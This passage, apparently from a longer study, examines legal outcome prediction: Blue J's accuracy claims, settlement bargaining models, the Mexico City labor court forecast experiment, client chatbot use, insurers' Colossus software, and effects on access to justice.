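When UCI Law, a Californian law school, adopted Blue J's software, it published a company description saying that the software predicts court outcomes "with 90% accuracy". In *Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code*, Griffin and Alarie (2022) claim an average accuracy of 94.7%, and at least 90% on every US tax question the product covers. Both work for Blue J, where Alarie is chief executive.

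Blue J's researchers explain how the company's models were tested. For each legal question, such as whether a worker is an employee or a contractor, they read past decisions and coded the facts by hand. The company then tested each model on cases held back from its training. The facts came from the decisions themselves, so the models were categorizing decided cases rather than forecasting new ones, with the same risk of leakage as in the Strasbourg studies. A tax adviser using the software has to enter the facts before any judge has found them.

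Griffin and Alarie also give a base rate for one topic, taxpayers' attempts to have their income taxed as if a related person or company had earned it. Courts accepted these arrangements in only 5.8% of past rulings involving income from services. Always predicting that the taxpayer would lose would therefore be right about 94% of the time, almost exactly the average accuracy that Blue J claims. Other topics may be more evenly balanced, since the company says it picks questions with considerable legal uncertainty, and 90% accuracy on those would be much more impressive. An outsider can't tell how balanced they are without their base rates. Griffin and Alarie add that users disagree with the predictions less than 2% of the time, but this measures how plausible the predictions look to tax advisers, who seldom find out what a court would have decided.

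To its credit, Blue J published forecasts that others could check. TaxProf Blog's *Blue J Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code* (2022) lists several from 2021, including a 68% chance that the tax authority's challenge would fail in a case involving the drug company Perrigo, and a 77% chance that another taxpayer would lose its appeal. In their review of the year, Griffin and Alarie discussed the forecasts' lessons for tax law but did not say how many came true. Even if they had, a handful of cases would have been weak evidence. Dozens of such forecasts, made before the rulings and then scored, would be better evidence than the 94.7%.

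For tax planning, the effect of a particular change on the predicted probability may matter more than the probability itself. Blue J estimated that a change Uber made to its contracts in 2020 made some drivers 23% more likely to count as contractors for federal tax, and that a healthcare payment shifted the likelihood by 32% toward employee status. A company can use such estimates before any dispute begins. They have the same weakness as Pre/Dicta's comparison of law firms, because companies that pay for healthcare may also treat their workers as employees in ways that the data doesn't record.

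### What is a claim worth?

Valuing a claim requires predicting how much it will bring as well as who will win. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) reports that AI is helping plaintiffs' firms find the cases most likely to produce a large jury award. Rabb's *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026) describes firms that test their arguments on online mock juries of up to 1,200 people and search data for sympathetic jurors and courts. A Massachusetts defense lawyer told Rabb about a brain injury trial in which the other side had found the jurors' social media posts, property records and jobs within an hour of seeing their names.

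This shows that plaintiffs' firms are buying such tools, but it is weak evidence that the tools raise awards. The accounts come from insurers and their defense lawyers, who have their own reasons to complain about large verdicts, and a well-prepared firm might have won as much without the software. Award amounts are also likely to be hard to predict, since the Strasbourg compensation model did worst on the largest awards, which are the ones these firms want. An insurer could build a much better model from its own files on thousands of paid claims, including private settlements, than any outsider could from PACER.

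### What lawyers use

Since 2025, law firms have been buying general AI assistants much faster than forecasting tools. In an International Legal Technology Association survey of more than 500 firms, 94% were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80% a year earlier (Ambrogi, 2026, *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*). Microsoft 365 Copilot led with 76%, followed by CoCounsel and Claude with 44% each and Harvey with 43%. The most common uses were drafting, meeting notes, legal research and summarizing long documents. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) covers 40 firms with 500 or more lawyers that described their technology. All 40 said they had used legal AI tools in 2025, though many of their lawyers had not yet started using them.

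Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, surveyed more than 400 company lawyers and other in-house litigation staff in September 2025. *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (Basu, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents' organizations used customized generative AI, but only 28% used predictive analytics, the least popular AI tool for preventing litigation.

Vendors report higher figures. In a 2026 survey of 207 law firm professionals, LexisNexis found that 86% of those at firms with more than 50 lawyers had used legal analytics in litigation, compared with 44% at smaller firms. Every respondent agreed that analytics add value, which suggests that few sceptics answered. Even among such users, forecasting is less common than background research. In a Lex Machina survey reported in Legaltech Monitor's *Using Litigation Analytics Is Now ‘Table Stakes,’ Lex Machina Survey Finds*,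 79% used the data to study judges, parties and opposing lawyers, and 48% to predict outcomes. The survey also found that 75% used the data to win clients. A chart of a judge's past rulings can impress them even if it doesn't help to predict future rulings.

Blue J has followed the market into generative AI. It now sells a system that answers tax research questions, mostly to accountants, and raised US$122 million in August 2025, according to U of T Magazine's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Lawyer*. Nearly 5,000 firms use the system, and users report accurate results for 99.9% of queries, according to the same article. That figure covers answers to research questions and is separate from the older claim about predicting court outcomes.

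A lawyer who has one of these assistants can also ask it for a forecast, as the lawyers who tested three of them on the Chatrie case did. The forecast can draw on the complaint and the briefs, which Pre/Dicta does not use, but it comes with no record of the judge's past rulings or the assistant's past accuracy. Language models could also improve the older products. A program that reads the judge's order can record that the motion succeeded on two of five claims and that the plaintiff is allowed to try again, instead of relying on a clerk's label or the code on the cover sheet.

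## Do forecasts make parties settle?

Most civil cases end without a trial, so a forecast of the judgment is useful mainly for estimating what a settlement is worth. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Big Data* (Stevenson and Wagoner, 2015) describes lawyers as bargaining in the shadow of trial, adjusting their tactics to what they expect a court to do. When the two sides expect different outcomes, they may fail to settle even though a trial will cost them both money. A forecast could remove that obstacle if both sides believed it.

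### When a deal is possible

Suppose a plaintiff thinks she has a probability p of winning a judgment of J, and that going on with the case will cost her a further C₁. On average she expects to end up with pJ − C₁, so she will accept no less than that. The defendant puts her chance of winning at q and expects to spend a further C₂, so he will pay no more than qJ + C₂. They can make a deal if her minimum is no higher than his maximum:

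pJ − C₁ ≤ qJ + C₂

Rearranging gives

(p − q)J ≤ C₁ + C₂

The left side is how much the parties disagree about the claim's value, and the right side is how much they would save in total by settling.

Suppose a plaintiff would receive $100,000 if she won, and a trial would cost each side another $15,000. She puts her chances at 70% and the defendant puts them at 35%. She wants at least $55,000 and he will pay at most $50,000, so they go to trial and spend $30,000 between them. If they both came to believe that her chances were 50%, she would accept anything above $35,000 and he would pay up to $65,000, and the amounts in between would be their settlement range.

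The formula assumes that each side pays its own costs whoever wins, that the two sides agree about the size of the judgment, and that neither minds risk or delay. A plaintiff who needs the money now will accept less, which widens the range of possible settlements.

Settling saves only the costs still to come, so a disagreement that allows a deal early in a case can prevent one just before judgment. If each side had $5,000 left to spend, a disagreement of more than 10 percentage points would rule out a deal, compared with 30 points when each had $15,000 left.

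An uncertain forecast can still help parties settle. Lera and colleagues' model of civil lawsuits gave its least certain forecasts in hard cases, but a forecast of roughly even odds is useful when both parties expect to win. An inaccurate forecast can also lead to a settlement. If both sides believe a mistaken forecast that the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, they can settle just as easily, for between $75,000 and $105,000, and the defendant will overpay. A rise in settlements may therefore show that the parties believed a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast was accurate.

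### Honest mistakes and self-serving ones

In this formula, only optimism can prevent a settlement. If the plaintiff rates her chances of winning lower than the defendant does, p − q is negative and the settlement range is wider than the parties' combined costs.

Parties who aren't optimists by nature can still disagree about the odds. In a 1984 article, George Priest and Benjamin Klein assumed that each side estimates the strength of the case with some random error. In a very strong case, a small error hardly changes the estimated odds, so both sides put the plaintiff's chances near 95% and settle. In a close case, the same error can move one side's estimate to 70% and the other's to 35%. Most of the cases that reach judgment should therefore be close ones. Under certain conditions, such as equal stakes for both sides, plaintiffs should win about half of them whatever the law is. This is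 the best-known account of the selection effect, the distortion that arises because cases that reach judgment differ from those that settle.

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein emphasized another source of optimism, self-serving bias, which leads people to read ambiguous evidence in their own favor. In experiments they reviewed in 1997, pairs who read the case file before learning which side they were on settled more often than pairs who knew their side from the start. The law students in Eigen and Listokin's moot courts had the same bias.

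A shared forecast should work well against random errors, because it replaces each side's separate mistake with a single shared one. It may do less against self-serving bias, since someone who has read the whole file as favorable can also find reasons why their case is an exception to the statistics.

### Are litigated cases really close?

Researchers have usually tested Priest and Klein's hypothesis by counting how often plaintiffs win. Stiglitz points out that a 50% win rate could come from cases that were all toss-ups or from an equal mix of certain wins and certain losses. Only the first would fit the theory. Because the Supreme Court model gives each case a probability before the decision, Stiglitz could look at the odds directly. The predicted probabilities of reversal in the 2024 term clustered a little above 50%, and there were few cases that the petitioner was sure to lose. Stiglitz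 concludes that this largely supports the hypothesis, after allowing for the way the Court chooses its cases.

That allowance has to be large. The justices have little reason to take a case that is sure to lose, so such cases would be rare on their docket even if nobody ever settled. A model that lacks information will also produce probabilities near the middle, even for cases whose outcome is obvious to any lawyer who has read the briefs. Trial courts would be a better place for the test, because most settlements happen there.

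### What only one side knows

Parties can fail to settle without anyone making a mistake. In Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model, this happens because one side knows something about the case that the other doesn't.

In a version of the same $100,000 claim, with $15,000 in costs on each side, only the defendant knows how his main witness will hold up under questioning. The plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning if the witness is shaky and a 30% chance if the witness is solid, but she knows only that half of such witnesses are shaky. A defendant with a shaky witness would pay up to $85,000 to settle, and one with a solid witness up to $45,000. If she demands $45,000, every defendant pays. If she demands $85,000, half of them pay and the other half go to trial, where she can expect $30,000 minus her $15,000 in costs. The higher demand gets her $50,000 on average, so she does better with it, and half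 of the cases go to trial.

Each of those cases had a settlement range, but the plaintiff couldn't tell which one applied to her. A model trained on court files would estimate her chances at 50%, which she already knew.

A forecast that gave even a rough indication of whether the witness was shaky could help. Suppose it sorted the cases into two equal groups, one with 40% shaky witnesses and one with 60%. In the first group, demanding $85,000 would bring the plaintiff only $43,000 on average, so she would ask for $45,000 and every case would settle. In the second group, she would still demand $85,000, and 40% of the defendants would refuse and go to trial. Trials would fall from 50% of all cases to 20%.

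But the same kind of forecast can also cause trials. If only 40% of all witnesses were shaky, then without a forecast she would ask every defendant for $45,000 and no case would go to trial. If a forecast sorted the cases into two equal groups, with 20% and 60% shaky witnesses, she would raise her demand to $85,000 in the second group, and a fifth of all cases would go to trial. Whether better information for one side leads to more settlements depends on what that side would have demanded without it.

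Another approach is to predict the other party's bottom line instead of the court's decision. In an online experiment registered with the American Economic Association (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), pairs of people divide 100 points. Each person privately knows how many points they will get if they fail to agree, and each sends a request to a platform. If the requests add up to more than 100, the ordinary platform recommends giving up. In another version, an algorithm uses the requests to estimate what each person would get without a deal, then proposes a split. For example, if two people ask for 60 and 55, and the algorithm estimates that they would get 45 and 35 without a deal, it proposes 55 and 45. Either person can refuse. The researchers noted in July 2026 that requests were not significantly different with the algorithm, so there was no clear sign that people had begun to exaggerate because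 the algorithm would close the gap for them.

### Predictions in a Mexico City court

The best evidence on real lawsuits comes from Mexico City's labor court, where Sadka, Seira and Woodruff gave predictions to the parties in ongoing cases. They released the study as a working paper, *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, in 2018, revised it in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2024.

In *Bargaining through Agents Podcast Transcript* (2025), an interview by the Oxford research center CSAE, Sadka explains that Mexico has no unemployment insurance. Workers who lose their jobs depend on severance pay from their employers and can sue if they don't get it. The court in Mexico City received more than 35,000 cases a year and finished fewer than 30,000. About 55% ended in a settlement, compared with 80% to 90% in richer countries. A trial was a poor alternative for workers, because more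 than half of those who won a judgment could not collect anything.

Both sides were optimistic. In the first group of cases, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, and the employers' lawyers put their own at 68%, which implies a 32% chance for the workers. By the formula above, this gap of 47 percentage points rules out a deal unless the remaining costs are nearly half of the award. The workers also expected an award more than twice as large as the employers did. Only 27% of the workers knew that the law entitled them to 90 days' wages.

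Sadka and colleagues built a "calculator" from about 5,000 concluded cases, most of them filed in 2011, though the first phase used a smaller set of 2,158. The calculator used only facts from the worker's complaint, such as wage, working hours and years of service, so its predictions were true forecasts. It predicted how likely the case was to end in a settlement, a judgment or some other way, how much the worker would receive in each event, and how long the case would take. On one sample sheet, the worker's legal entitlement was 44,110 pesos, but the expected payout was 18,699.

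A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining the sheet to whoever had come to the hearing, and warned them that the numbers were averages from past cases. The parties could then ask to negotiate with the help of a conciliator, a court employee who tries to bring the two sides to an agreement. The researchers decided at random which cases got predictions, and repeated the experiment at different points in a dispute:

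| Phase | Number | Settled without predictions | Settled with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hearings at any stage, one section of the court, 2016 | 636 cases | 6% the same day | 11% the same day |
| 2. First hearings, five sections, 2016–17 | 1,096 cases | 16% the same day | 20% the same day |
| 3. Dismissed workers who had not yet filed a case, 2017–18 | 1,929 workers | 39% within two months | 45% within two months |

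The published version of *Information and bargaining through agents* (2024) reports that the predictions nearly doubled settlement rates. That matches the first phase, but the rate rose by only about a quarter in the second and about a sixth in the third. The second-phase increase just missed even a lenient standard of statistical significance. Sadka and Molina (2025), in *Labour Justice Reform in Mexico*, put the calculator's effect at 33% to 50%. The gain was similar in all three phases, between four and six percentage points. The rate nearly doubled in the first phase in large part because so few cases settled on an ordinary day.

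### Was it the forecast?

The researchers gave some parties a leaflet about the conciliators without any predictions, to test whether simply reminding people that they could settle explained the result. The leaflet had no effect.

In the first phase, the researchers asked another group of parties to meet with a conciliator before the hearing, without giving them any predictions. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials, this raised same-day settlements by about five percentage points, as much as the calculator did. Sadka and Molina give a smaller increase of 25%. Since the researchers also invited the calculator group to negotiate, some of the calculator's effect may have come from getting the two sides to talk rather than from its predictions.

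The predictions changed people's beliefs only a little on average. In the third phase, workers' average estimate fell by six points from 89% after they saw the sheet, which left them far more optimistic than past cases justified. But 70% of the workers didn't lower their estimates at all, so the other 30% must have lowered theirs by around 20 points on average. A change that large in a minority could easily account for six extra settlements per hundred workers.

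People in the calculator group also didn't simply accept the predicted amount as a fair price. Only 29% of their settlements were within 25% of it, compared with 24% in the group without predictions.

### The worker has to be in the room

Most workers leave the hearing to their lawyer, and only 18% attended in the first two phases. The predictions raised the same-day settlement rate by about 15 percentage points in both phases when the worker was present, but had almost no effect when only the lawyer saw them.

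A prior wish to settle can't explain the effect among workers who attended, because the researchers chose at random who got predictions. If workers who attend are the ones who already want to settle, absent workers might have ignored the sheet anyway, but the evidence is against this. Without predictions, cases in which the worker had attended were hardly more likely to have settled 42 months later than other cases. The court also assigned hearing times at random, and workers came more often to the earliest and latest ones. When the researchers used this to correct for workers' choice to attend, the result barely changed.

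So the lawyers apparently kept the predictions to themselves, or passed them on without persuading anyone. They had a reason to, because lawyers and clients value time and risk differently, even when both gain from a larger award. A private lawyer typically charged about $100 to file a case and took 30% of whatever the worker recovered. To the typical worker in the survey, 30,000 pesos in three years was worth only about 8,900 today, compared with about 22,500 to a lawyer who discounts the future at 10% a year. An offer of 12,000 today would therefore be good for the worker and bad for the lawyer, who gets 30% either way. The lawyer can also take more risk, because the typical one had more than 30 cases open at once and the worker had only one.

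The lawyers in the first phase were as overconfident as their clients, so some of them may instead have honestly thought the sheet was wrong.

With private lawyers, the predictions raised the settlement rate by 19 percentage points when the worker was present. With public lawyers, they had no significant effect. This difference fits the explanation that private lawyers kept cases going because they gained from it, since public lawyers earned a fixed salary, charged their clients nothing and had less to gain from a longer case. But only 132 cases had a public lawyer, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect about as large as the one for private lawyers. Clients of public lawyers did know more about what was in their own lawsuits, but the study doesn't show that these lawyers were already giving good advice.

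### Did the workers do well out of it?

Seira told CSAE that the effect of predictions on settlement stayed constant for four years, which means that the predictions created new settlements and didn't just speed up ones that would have happened later. The 2020 working paper supports this for workers who attended the hearing. Predictions increased settlement more in their cases than in those of absent workers, by 13 percentage points on the day of the hearing and 11 points 42 months later.

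Across all cases, the long-run effect is less clear. After 42 months, 48% of the cases with predictions had settled, compared with 41% of the others. Court rulings that left the worker with nothing were less common among the cases with predictions, at 20% compared with 27%. Sadka and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the extra settlements were in cases that the worker would otherwise have lost. But the group with predictions had a larger share of cases from the second phase, when 70% of cases got predictions, compared with half in the first. The second-phase cases were newer and more likely to settle anyway. In the researchers' regression, which adjusts for the section of the court, the long-run effect was about nine percentage points where the worker had attended and slightly below zero where the worker hadn't. Because so few workers attended, the average effect across all cases is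 close to zero. The margins of error allow for a modest overall gain, but the raw seven-point difference probably overstates the effect.

To check whether workers had settled for too little, the researchers compared what workers received after paying their lawyers, discounting later payments. On average, the predictions made no significant difference to this sum. A second measure gives more weight to the difference between a small payment and none, and the predictions did improve that, though again only when the worker attended. Fewer workers seem to have come away with nothing, while a few may have given up the chance of a large award, which is probably a good trade for someone who has just lost a job.

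In the third phase, workers who received predictions were about seven percentage points less likely to report two months later that they had lacked money for food or stopped paying for a basic service such as water or electricity. They were not significantly happier.

In a related study published by EDI, a research program funded by the British government, the same researchers found that predictions alone didn't change how many workers sued. But fewer of those workers hired a lawyer through the touts at the court's entrance, and they got better lawyers. Better representation may be as valuable as a settlement, though it has little to do with bringing the two sides' expectations together.

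### One forecast or two

In Mexico, researchers working with the court provided the forecast. They had no stake in the case and explained the forecast to everyone who attended. Companies that buy litigation analytics usually do so privately, and the other side may buy a different product.

Private forecasts can push the parties' estimates apart. In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim, suppose the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 55% and the defendant puts it at 45%. They disagree by $10,000 and would save $30,000 by settling, so they can settle. Then each buys a forecast. Hers puts her chance at 68% and his puts it at 36%, and errors of this size are not unusual for such tools. They now disagree by $32,000, which is more than they would save, so there is no longer a settlement range. Before they bought the forecasts, doubt about their own judgment had kept their estimates close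 together.

The tools in this example have no bias in favor of their buyers, but a buyer can easily introduce one by trying several products and showing the other side only the most favorable result. The other side will suspect this and ignore the result, so the forecast only makes its buyer more stubborn. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on one tool and the facts to enter before either sees a result, as they might agree on a neutral expert to value a house.

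In a talk at the University of Hong Kong, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, Niblett (2025) listed higher settlement rates among the benefits that predictions can bring to the parties. Stiglitz cites a paper of the same title by Niblett and Benjamin Chen as empirical evidence that predictions influence the beliefs that lead to settlement. But parties who believe the same forecast still have to agree on how to divide what they save by settling.

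Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, expects AI to make the bargaining range visible, so that quick agreement near its middle could become normal. But he also expects sophisticated negotiators to move the range in their favor and to exploit whatever the other side still doesn't know. In the $100,000 example, parties who share a forecast of 50% still have a $30,000 range to bargain over. If the defendant persuades the plaintiff that her remaining costs will be $25,000 instead of $15,000, the lowest settlement she will accept falls from $35,000 to $25,000, even though they still agree on her chances of winning.

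### Clients who have asked a chatbot

Clients can now get private forecasts from chatbots for almost nothing, and lawyers have begun to complain. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys find that clients' use of AI makes cases harder to resolve, because it gives clients unrealistic expectations and irrelevant or inaccurate case law and leads them to second-guess their lawyers more often. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) relays similar accounts from November 2026. Patrick McEuen, director of operations at an Ohio law firm, described clients who say they expect a certain outcome because an AI system predicted it, even when their lawyers advise otherwise. Samanth Kompa, an employment lawyer in Ontario, has had frank conversations with clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers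 or co-workers. Both firms now cover AI in their agreements with new clients.

This could happen even with a good language model. The client describes the case as they see it, and leaves out a warning letter from the employer or doesn't know that it exists. The chatbot then forecasts the outcome of the case as described, which is stronger than the real one. The employer may also be getting a forecast based on its own side of the story. Forecasters of Strasbourg cases who had only the applicant's account faced a similar problem, but they could train their models on earlier accounts and the outcomes of those cases.

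Still, these are lawyers' impressions, without figures or a comparison with clients who hadn't used AI. Overconfident clients are also not new. The Mexican workers gave themselves an 89% chance before they had hired a lawyer. And lawyers see only some of the people who ask a chatbot about a claim. Someone who is told that their claim is hopeless, and believes it, may never call a law firm, so the clients who do call will tend to be those who got encouraging answers.

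Clients are sometimes right to second-guess their lawyers. In Mexico City, workers who heard the forecast directly were much more likely to settle than those whose lawyers alone heard it. The clients in the recent accounts also got forecasts without going through their lawyers, but apparently became more stubborn. The Mexican forecast sheet, however, used the outcomes of similar cases, included the odds of getting nothing, and went to both sides when they could negotiate. A chatbot could do much the same if both parties gave it the same file, but no one appears to have tested this in a court.

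### When encouragement becomes pressure

In the Mexican experiment, it is already hard to distinguish informing people from pushing them. In the first phase, both sides got the same sheet listing all the possible outcomes. For the second phase, the researchers shortened the sheet, partly at the suggestion of the court's conciliators, and made separate versions for workers and employers. Both versions gave the expected settlement. The worker's version also gave the share of workers without a settlement who collected nothing, while the employer's gave the average amount collected by workers who won. Each number was an honest estimate, but each side's sheet left out the figure that would have encouraged its reader to continue the case.

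A selection like that can produce a settlement between two people who were both realistic to begin with. The settlement may even be good for them, but they can't judge that from half of the forecast. The court also had its own interest in settlements, because its backlog was growing and each settlement removed a case.

Even a complete forecast can put pressure on the weaker side. The calculator was trained on cases from a court where employers often avoided paying, so it predicted that they would do so again. The worker on the sample sheet could expect less than half of what they were legally owed. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that people decide better when they know how the court really works. They are right about the individual worker, but an employer who reads the same sheet learns that breaking the law costs little, and can offer less.

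In the experiment, a party could decline to negotiate and continue with the hearing. Mexico's 2019 labor law instead makes most workers and employers try conciliation before a lawsuit. Sadka showed the experiment's early results to the group preparing the law. The worker has to attend in person and may bring a trusted companion, but a lawyer can't act as the worker's legal representative. These rules follow directly from the finding about who has to be present. They also mean that an inexperienced worker may face an employer who has been through conciliation many times.

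Sadka and Molina consider the results promising. The share of recorded disputes that ended in an agreement before a lawsuit rose from 72% in 2018 to 83% in 2024. However, the number of such agreements fell from about 576,000 to 452,000. The share rose because lawsuits fell faster, from about 227,000 to 95,000. The figures count only agreements and lawsuits, so they would leave out a worker who went to conciliation, got no offer and gave up. Lawsuits may have fallen partly because the new procedure resolved disputes and partly because workers abandoned their claims.

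Some courts have also used conciliation to keep cases away. The law lets a worker go to court if the conciliation center can't deliver its summons to the employer, but Sadka and Molina report that some state labor courts send such cases back for another attempt. In 2022 Mexico's Supreme Court ruled that workers must also try conciliation in pension disputes. A retired worker whose pension fund has paid too little now has to negotiate before a judge will hear the case, even though the sum owed is fixed.

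## Do forecasts widen or narrow access to justice?

The workers in the Mexico City experiment got a free forecast and someone to explain it, but low-income people in the United States get no legal help, or too little, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. Congress created the corporation in 1974 to fund free legal help for people who can't afford a lawyer. The 92% figure comes from the survey in its report *The Justice Gap* (2022), so it predates the public's use of chatbots.

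Legal aid offices turn away 49% of the eligible people who apply, or 1.8 million a year, for lack of resources. Of the people they help, 29% get a lawyer for the whole case, and the rest get advice or a brief service. A family of four qualifies in 2026 if it earns no more than $41,250 a year, according to Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*. Many families who earn more can't afford a lawyer either. The corporation uses these figures to support a request for $2.1 billion, more than twice what it says it needs to continue at its current level. People can disagree about what counts as too little help, but the number of people turned away is harder to dispute.

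### The hopeful case

Suppose a waitress believes her former employer owes her $4,000 in wages. A lawyer's opinion could easily cost her a tenth of that, and she would have to pay before knowing whether her claim was any good. With a free and reasonably accurate forecast, she could sue if her chances were 80% and drop the claim if they were 5%. A forecast helps only people who realize the law might be on their side. Westermann and Benyekhlef (2023), in *JusticeBot*, cite a 2009 Canadian study in which many people with legal problems did nothing, often because they thought nothing could be done.

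Forecasts could also persuade lawyers to take cases they now turn down. A lawyer on a contingency fee gets a share of what the client recovers, often a third, and nothing if the client loses. If a claim is worth $90,000 and will take $15,000 worth of the lawyer's time, the fee for winning is $30,000, so the lawyer needs a 50% chance of winning to break even. Suppose half of the people who call with such a claim have a 70% chance and the other half have a 20% chance, but the lawyer can't tell them apart. The average is 45%, so the lawyer turns everyone away. If a forecast separated the two groups, the lawyer would accept those with a 70% chance, and nobody would be worse off than before.

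By the same arithmetic, a forecast can also hurt clients. If the two groups had chances of 80% and 30%, the average would be 55%, and a lawyer without a forecast would take everyone. With a forecast, the lawyer would drop the weaker group, even though three in ten of those clients would have won. So better screening widens access where lawyers now refuse most callers, and can narrow it where they now accept most of them.

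Legal aid offices don't depend on client fees, so they can choose cases by how much difference a lawyer would make. One tenant facing eviction might have an 80% chance of keeping her apartment without a lawyer and a 90% chance with one, while another has a 20% chance without a lawyer and a 50% chance with one. An office that used forecasts to pick the tenant most likely to win would help the first and raise her chances by ten percentage points, when it could have raised the other's by thirty. Ordinary forecasts are based on how similar cases ended with whatever help people had at the time, so they don't estimate how much a lawyer would improve someone's chances.

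Callers to legal aid programs may wait on hold for hours to find out whether they qualify. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) worked with four programs in Missouri on using AI to screen tenants. Tenants describe their problem on a phone, and a language model compares the description with the local program's rules, asks follow-up questions and gives a provisional answer. The researchers tested eight models on 16 made-up problems under three programs' rules. The best, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of 0.82. The most serious error is turning away someone who might qualify, which the eight models together did 3 times out of a possible 184. They were much more likely to ask an unnecessary question or accept someone they should have refused.

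This tool checks eligibility and doesn't forecast anyone's chance of winning, although the two can overlap. One program, for example, considers whether the tenant has "good claims" against the landlord. A legal aid lawyer who read 11 test conversations judged the result correct in 73% of them. The lawyer also found that the model often left out a useful question and didn't always recognize how serious a flimsy door or lock could be.

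### When only one side has the forecast

Engstrom and Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, accept that some legal technology will help both sides, but expect the most powerful tools to favor repeat players, such as insurers and large companies, which deal with many similar claims. Their main reason is that repeat players have more data. About half of injury claims by people with lawyers settle before anyone files a lawsuit, and the sums usually stay private. An insurer has thousands of these settlements in its own files, while the injured person has one claim and nothing to compare it with. Engstrom and Engstrom quote the law professor Stephen Yeazell's observation that anyone can look up the price of a ten-year-old car but not the going rate for a broken leg and three weeks off work.

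The party without a forecast can lose a lot of money this way. Take a claim worth $100,000 in which the plaintiff has a true 60% chance of winning and going on would cost each side $15,000. The defendant has a good forecast, so he would pay up to $75,000 to settle. The plaintiff has none and puts her chances at 40%, so she will accept anything above

0.4 × $100,000 − $15,000 = $25,000

If the defendant offers $30,000, the plaintiff may accept it with relief. If both had seen the forecast, she would have wanted at least $45,000, and the middle of the settlement range would have been $60,000. The case settles either way, so counting settlements would not reveal her loss.

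This example depends on the plaintiff being too pessimistic, but most people who sue seem too optimistic, as the Mexican workers were. If she had put her chances at 85%, she would have held out for $70,000, and an accurate forecast would have lowered her minimum to $45,000. Forecasts may therefore often reduce what claimants ask for. But pessimists are probably more common among people who accept an insurer's first offer or never make a claim, and studies of litigants leave those people out.

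The best-documented one-sided tool is Colossus, a program for valuing injury claims that Allstate first used in the 1990s and most large American car insurers have used since. Before Colossus, adjusters, the employees who decide what to offer, multiplied the victim's total medical bills by two or three and corrected the result from experience. With Colossus, the adjuster answers questions about the injury, the treatment and who was at fault. The software converts the answers into points, and the points into a settlement range that depends on the insurer's settings. At some insurers, adjusters need a supervisor's permission to go above the range. The consulting firm McKinsey found that Allstate's payments on these claims fell by about 20%.

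Some of that fall may be legitimate, because the software probably made offers more consistent and reduced payments for fraudulent claims. But critics, including former insurance employees, say some insurers left large jury awards out of the data or lowered all results by 10% to 20%. In 2010, Allstate reached a $10 million settlement with regulators and agreed to change how it handled claims, although the regulators' investigation found no systematic underpayment.

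Having her own forecast wouldn't fully protect the plaintiff. A 20% cut would reduce the $60,000 settlement to $48,000, which is still more than the $45,000 she could expect from continuing the case. To make the insurer raise its offer, she would have to refuse more money than she could expect from a trial, and someone with a single claim and unpaid medical bills can seldom take that risk. Her lawyer may not want a trial either. Engstrom and Engstrom point out that the median jury award in a car accident case was $17,000 in 2005, which would bring the lawyer only about $5,500. McKinsey had advised Allstate to "win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law".

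Walmart has developed tools with the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the technology company LegalMation for disputes with employees and slip-and-fall claims by customers. The tools reportedly forecast the outcome of a case and the cost of fighting it from facts including who the plaintiff's lawyer is. A company with such a forecast can settle early with plaintiffs who have strong claims and good lawyers, and fight the rest. A plaintiff with a decent claim but a mediocre lawyer could then get a worse offer than one with the same claim and a better lawyer.

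Engstrom and Engstrom concede that a defendant sometimes gains by sharing what it knows, because a plaintiff who learns that her claim is weak may settle without an expensive fight. A defendant has much less reason to share a forecast that the plaintiff will win.

### Plaintiffs' firms have data too

A large injury firm is also a repeat player and can learn from thousands of its own settlements. PYMNTS reports that generative AI has made it cheaper for such firms to build cases that used to be too small to justify the expense. For example, a lawyer with a one-third fee and a 60% chance of winning needs a claim of $75,000 to break even on $15,000 worth of work. If AI reduced the work to $5,000, a claim of $25,000 would be enough.

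For someone whose $30,000 claim every firm has turned down, that is better access to justice. Insurers call it a threat. Brian McCarthy, who runs a group of Florida insurance firms, told Rabb that the competition is now plaintiffs' lawyers, not other insurers. The new claims may well include both good ones that insurers would never have had to pay before and poor ones that are cheaper to settle than to fight.

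Like the reports of larger awards, these accounts come mostly from the insurers' side. Insurance Journal, which published Rabb's article, could not reach the plaintiffs' firm at the center of its main story. The insurers' losses also began more than a decade before law firms could use chatbots. Commercial vehicle insurance in the US made an underwriting loss of $4.9 billion in 2024, its 14th losing year in a row.

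Many of the firms in these accounts want trucking accident cases, because trucks have to carry large insurance policies. PYMNTS cites an estimate that 56 firms pursuing transport claims spend more than $228 million a year on search advertising. The firms aren't looking for the typical legal aid client, such as a tenant facing eviction. No firm will spend heavily on advertising to reach her, because even if she wins there may be no money for the firm to share.

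### Whose cases look weak?

When lawyers use forecasts to screen callers, they rely on the outcomes of earlier cases, which depended partly on who had a lawyer. For example, two groups of workers might have equally good claims, winning 60% of the time with a lawyer and 20% without one. If 90% of the first group had a lawyer but only 10% of the second did, the first group would have won 56% of its cases and the second 24%. A model that doesn't account for who had a lawyer would then give a new caller from the second group a 24% chance of winning. A lawyer may turn that caller away, even though the caller would have a 60% chance with the lawyer's help.

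The 24% forecast would be well calibrated, but it would not separate people's chances with a lawyer from their chances without one. Recording who had a lawyer would help, but if few people in the group had one, the model would have few examples to learn from. Lawyers also pick cases they expect to win, so in real data part of the gap between 60% and 20% would come from stronger claims.

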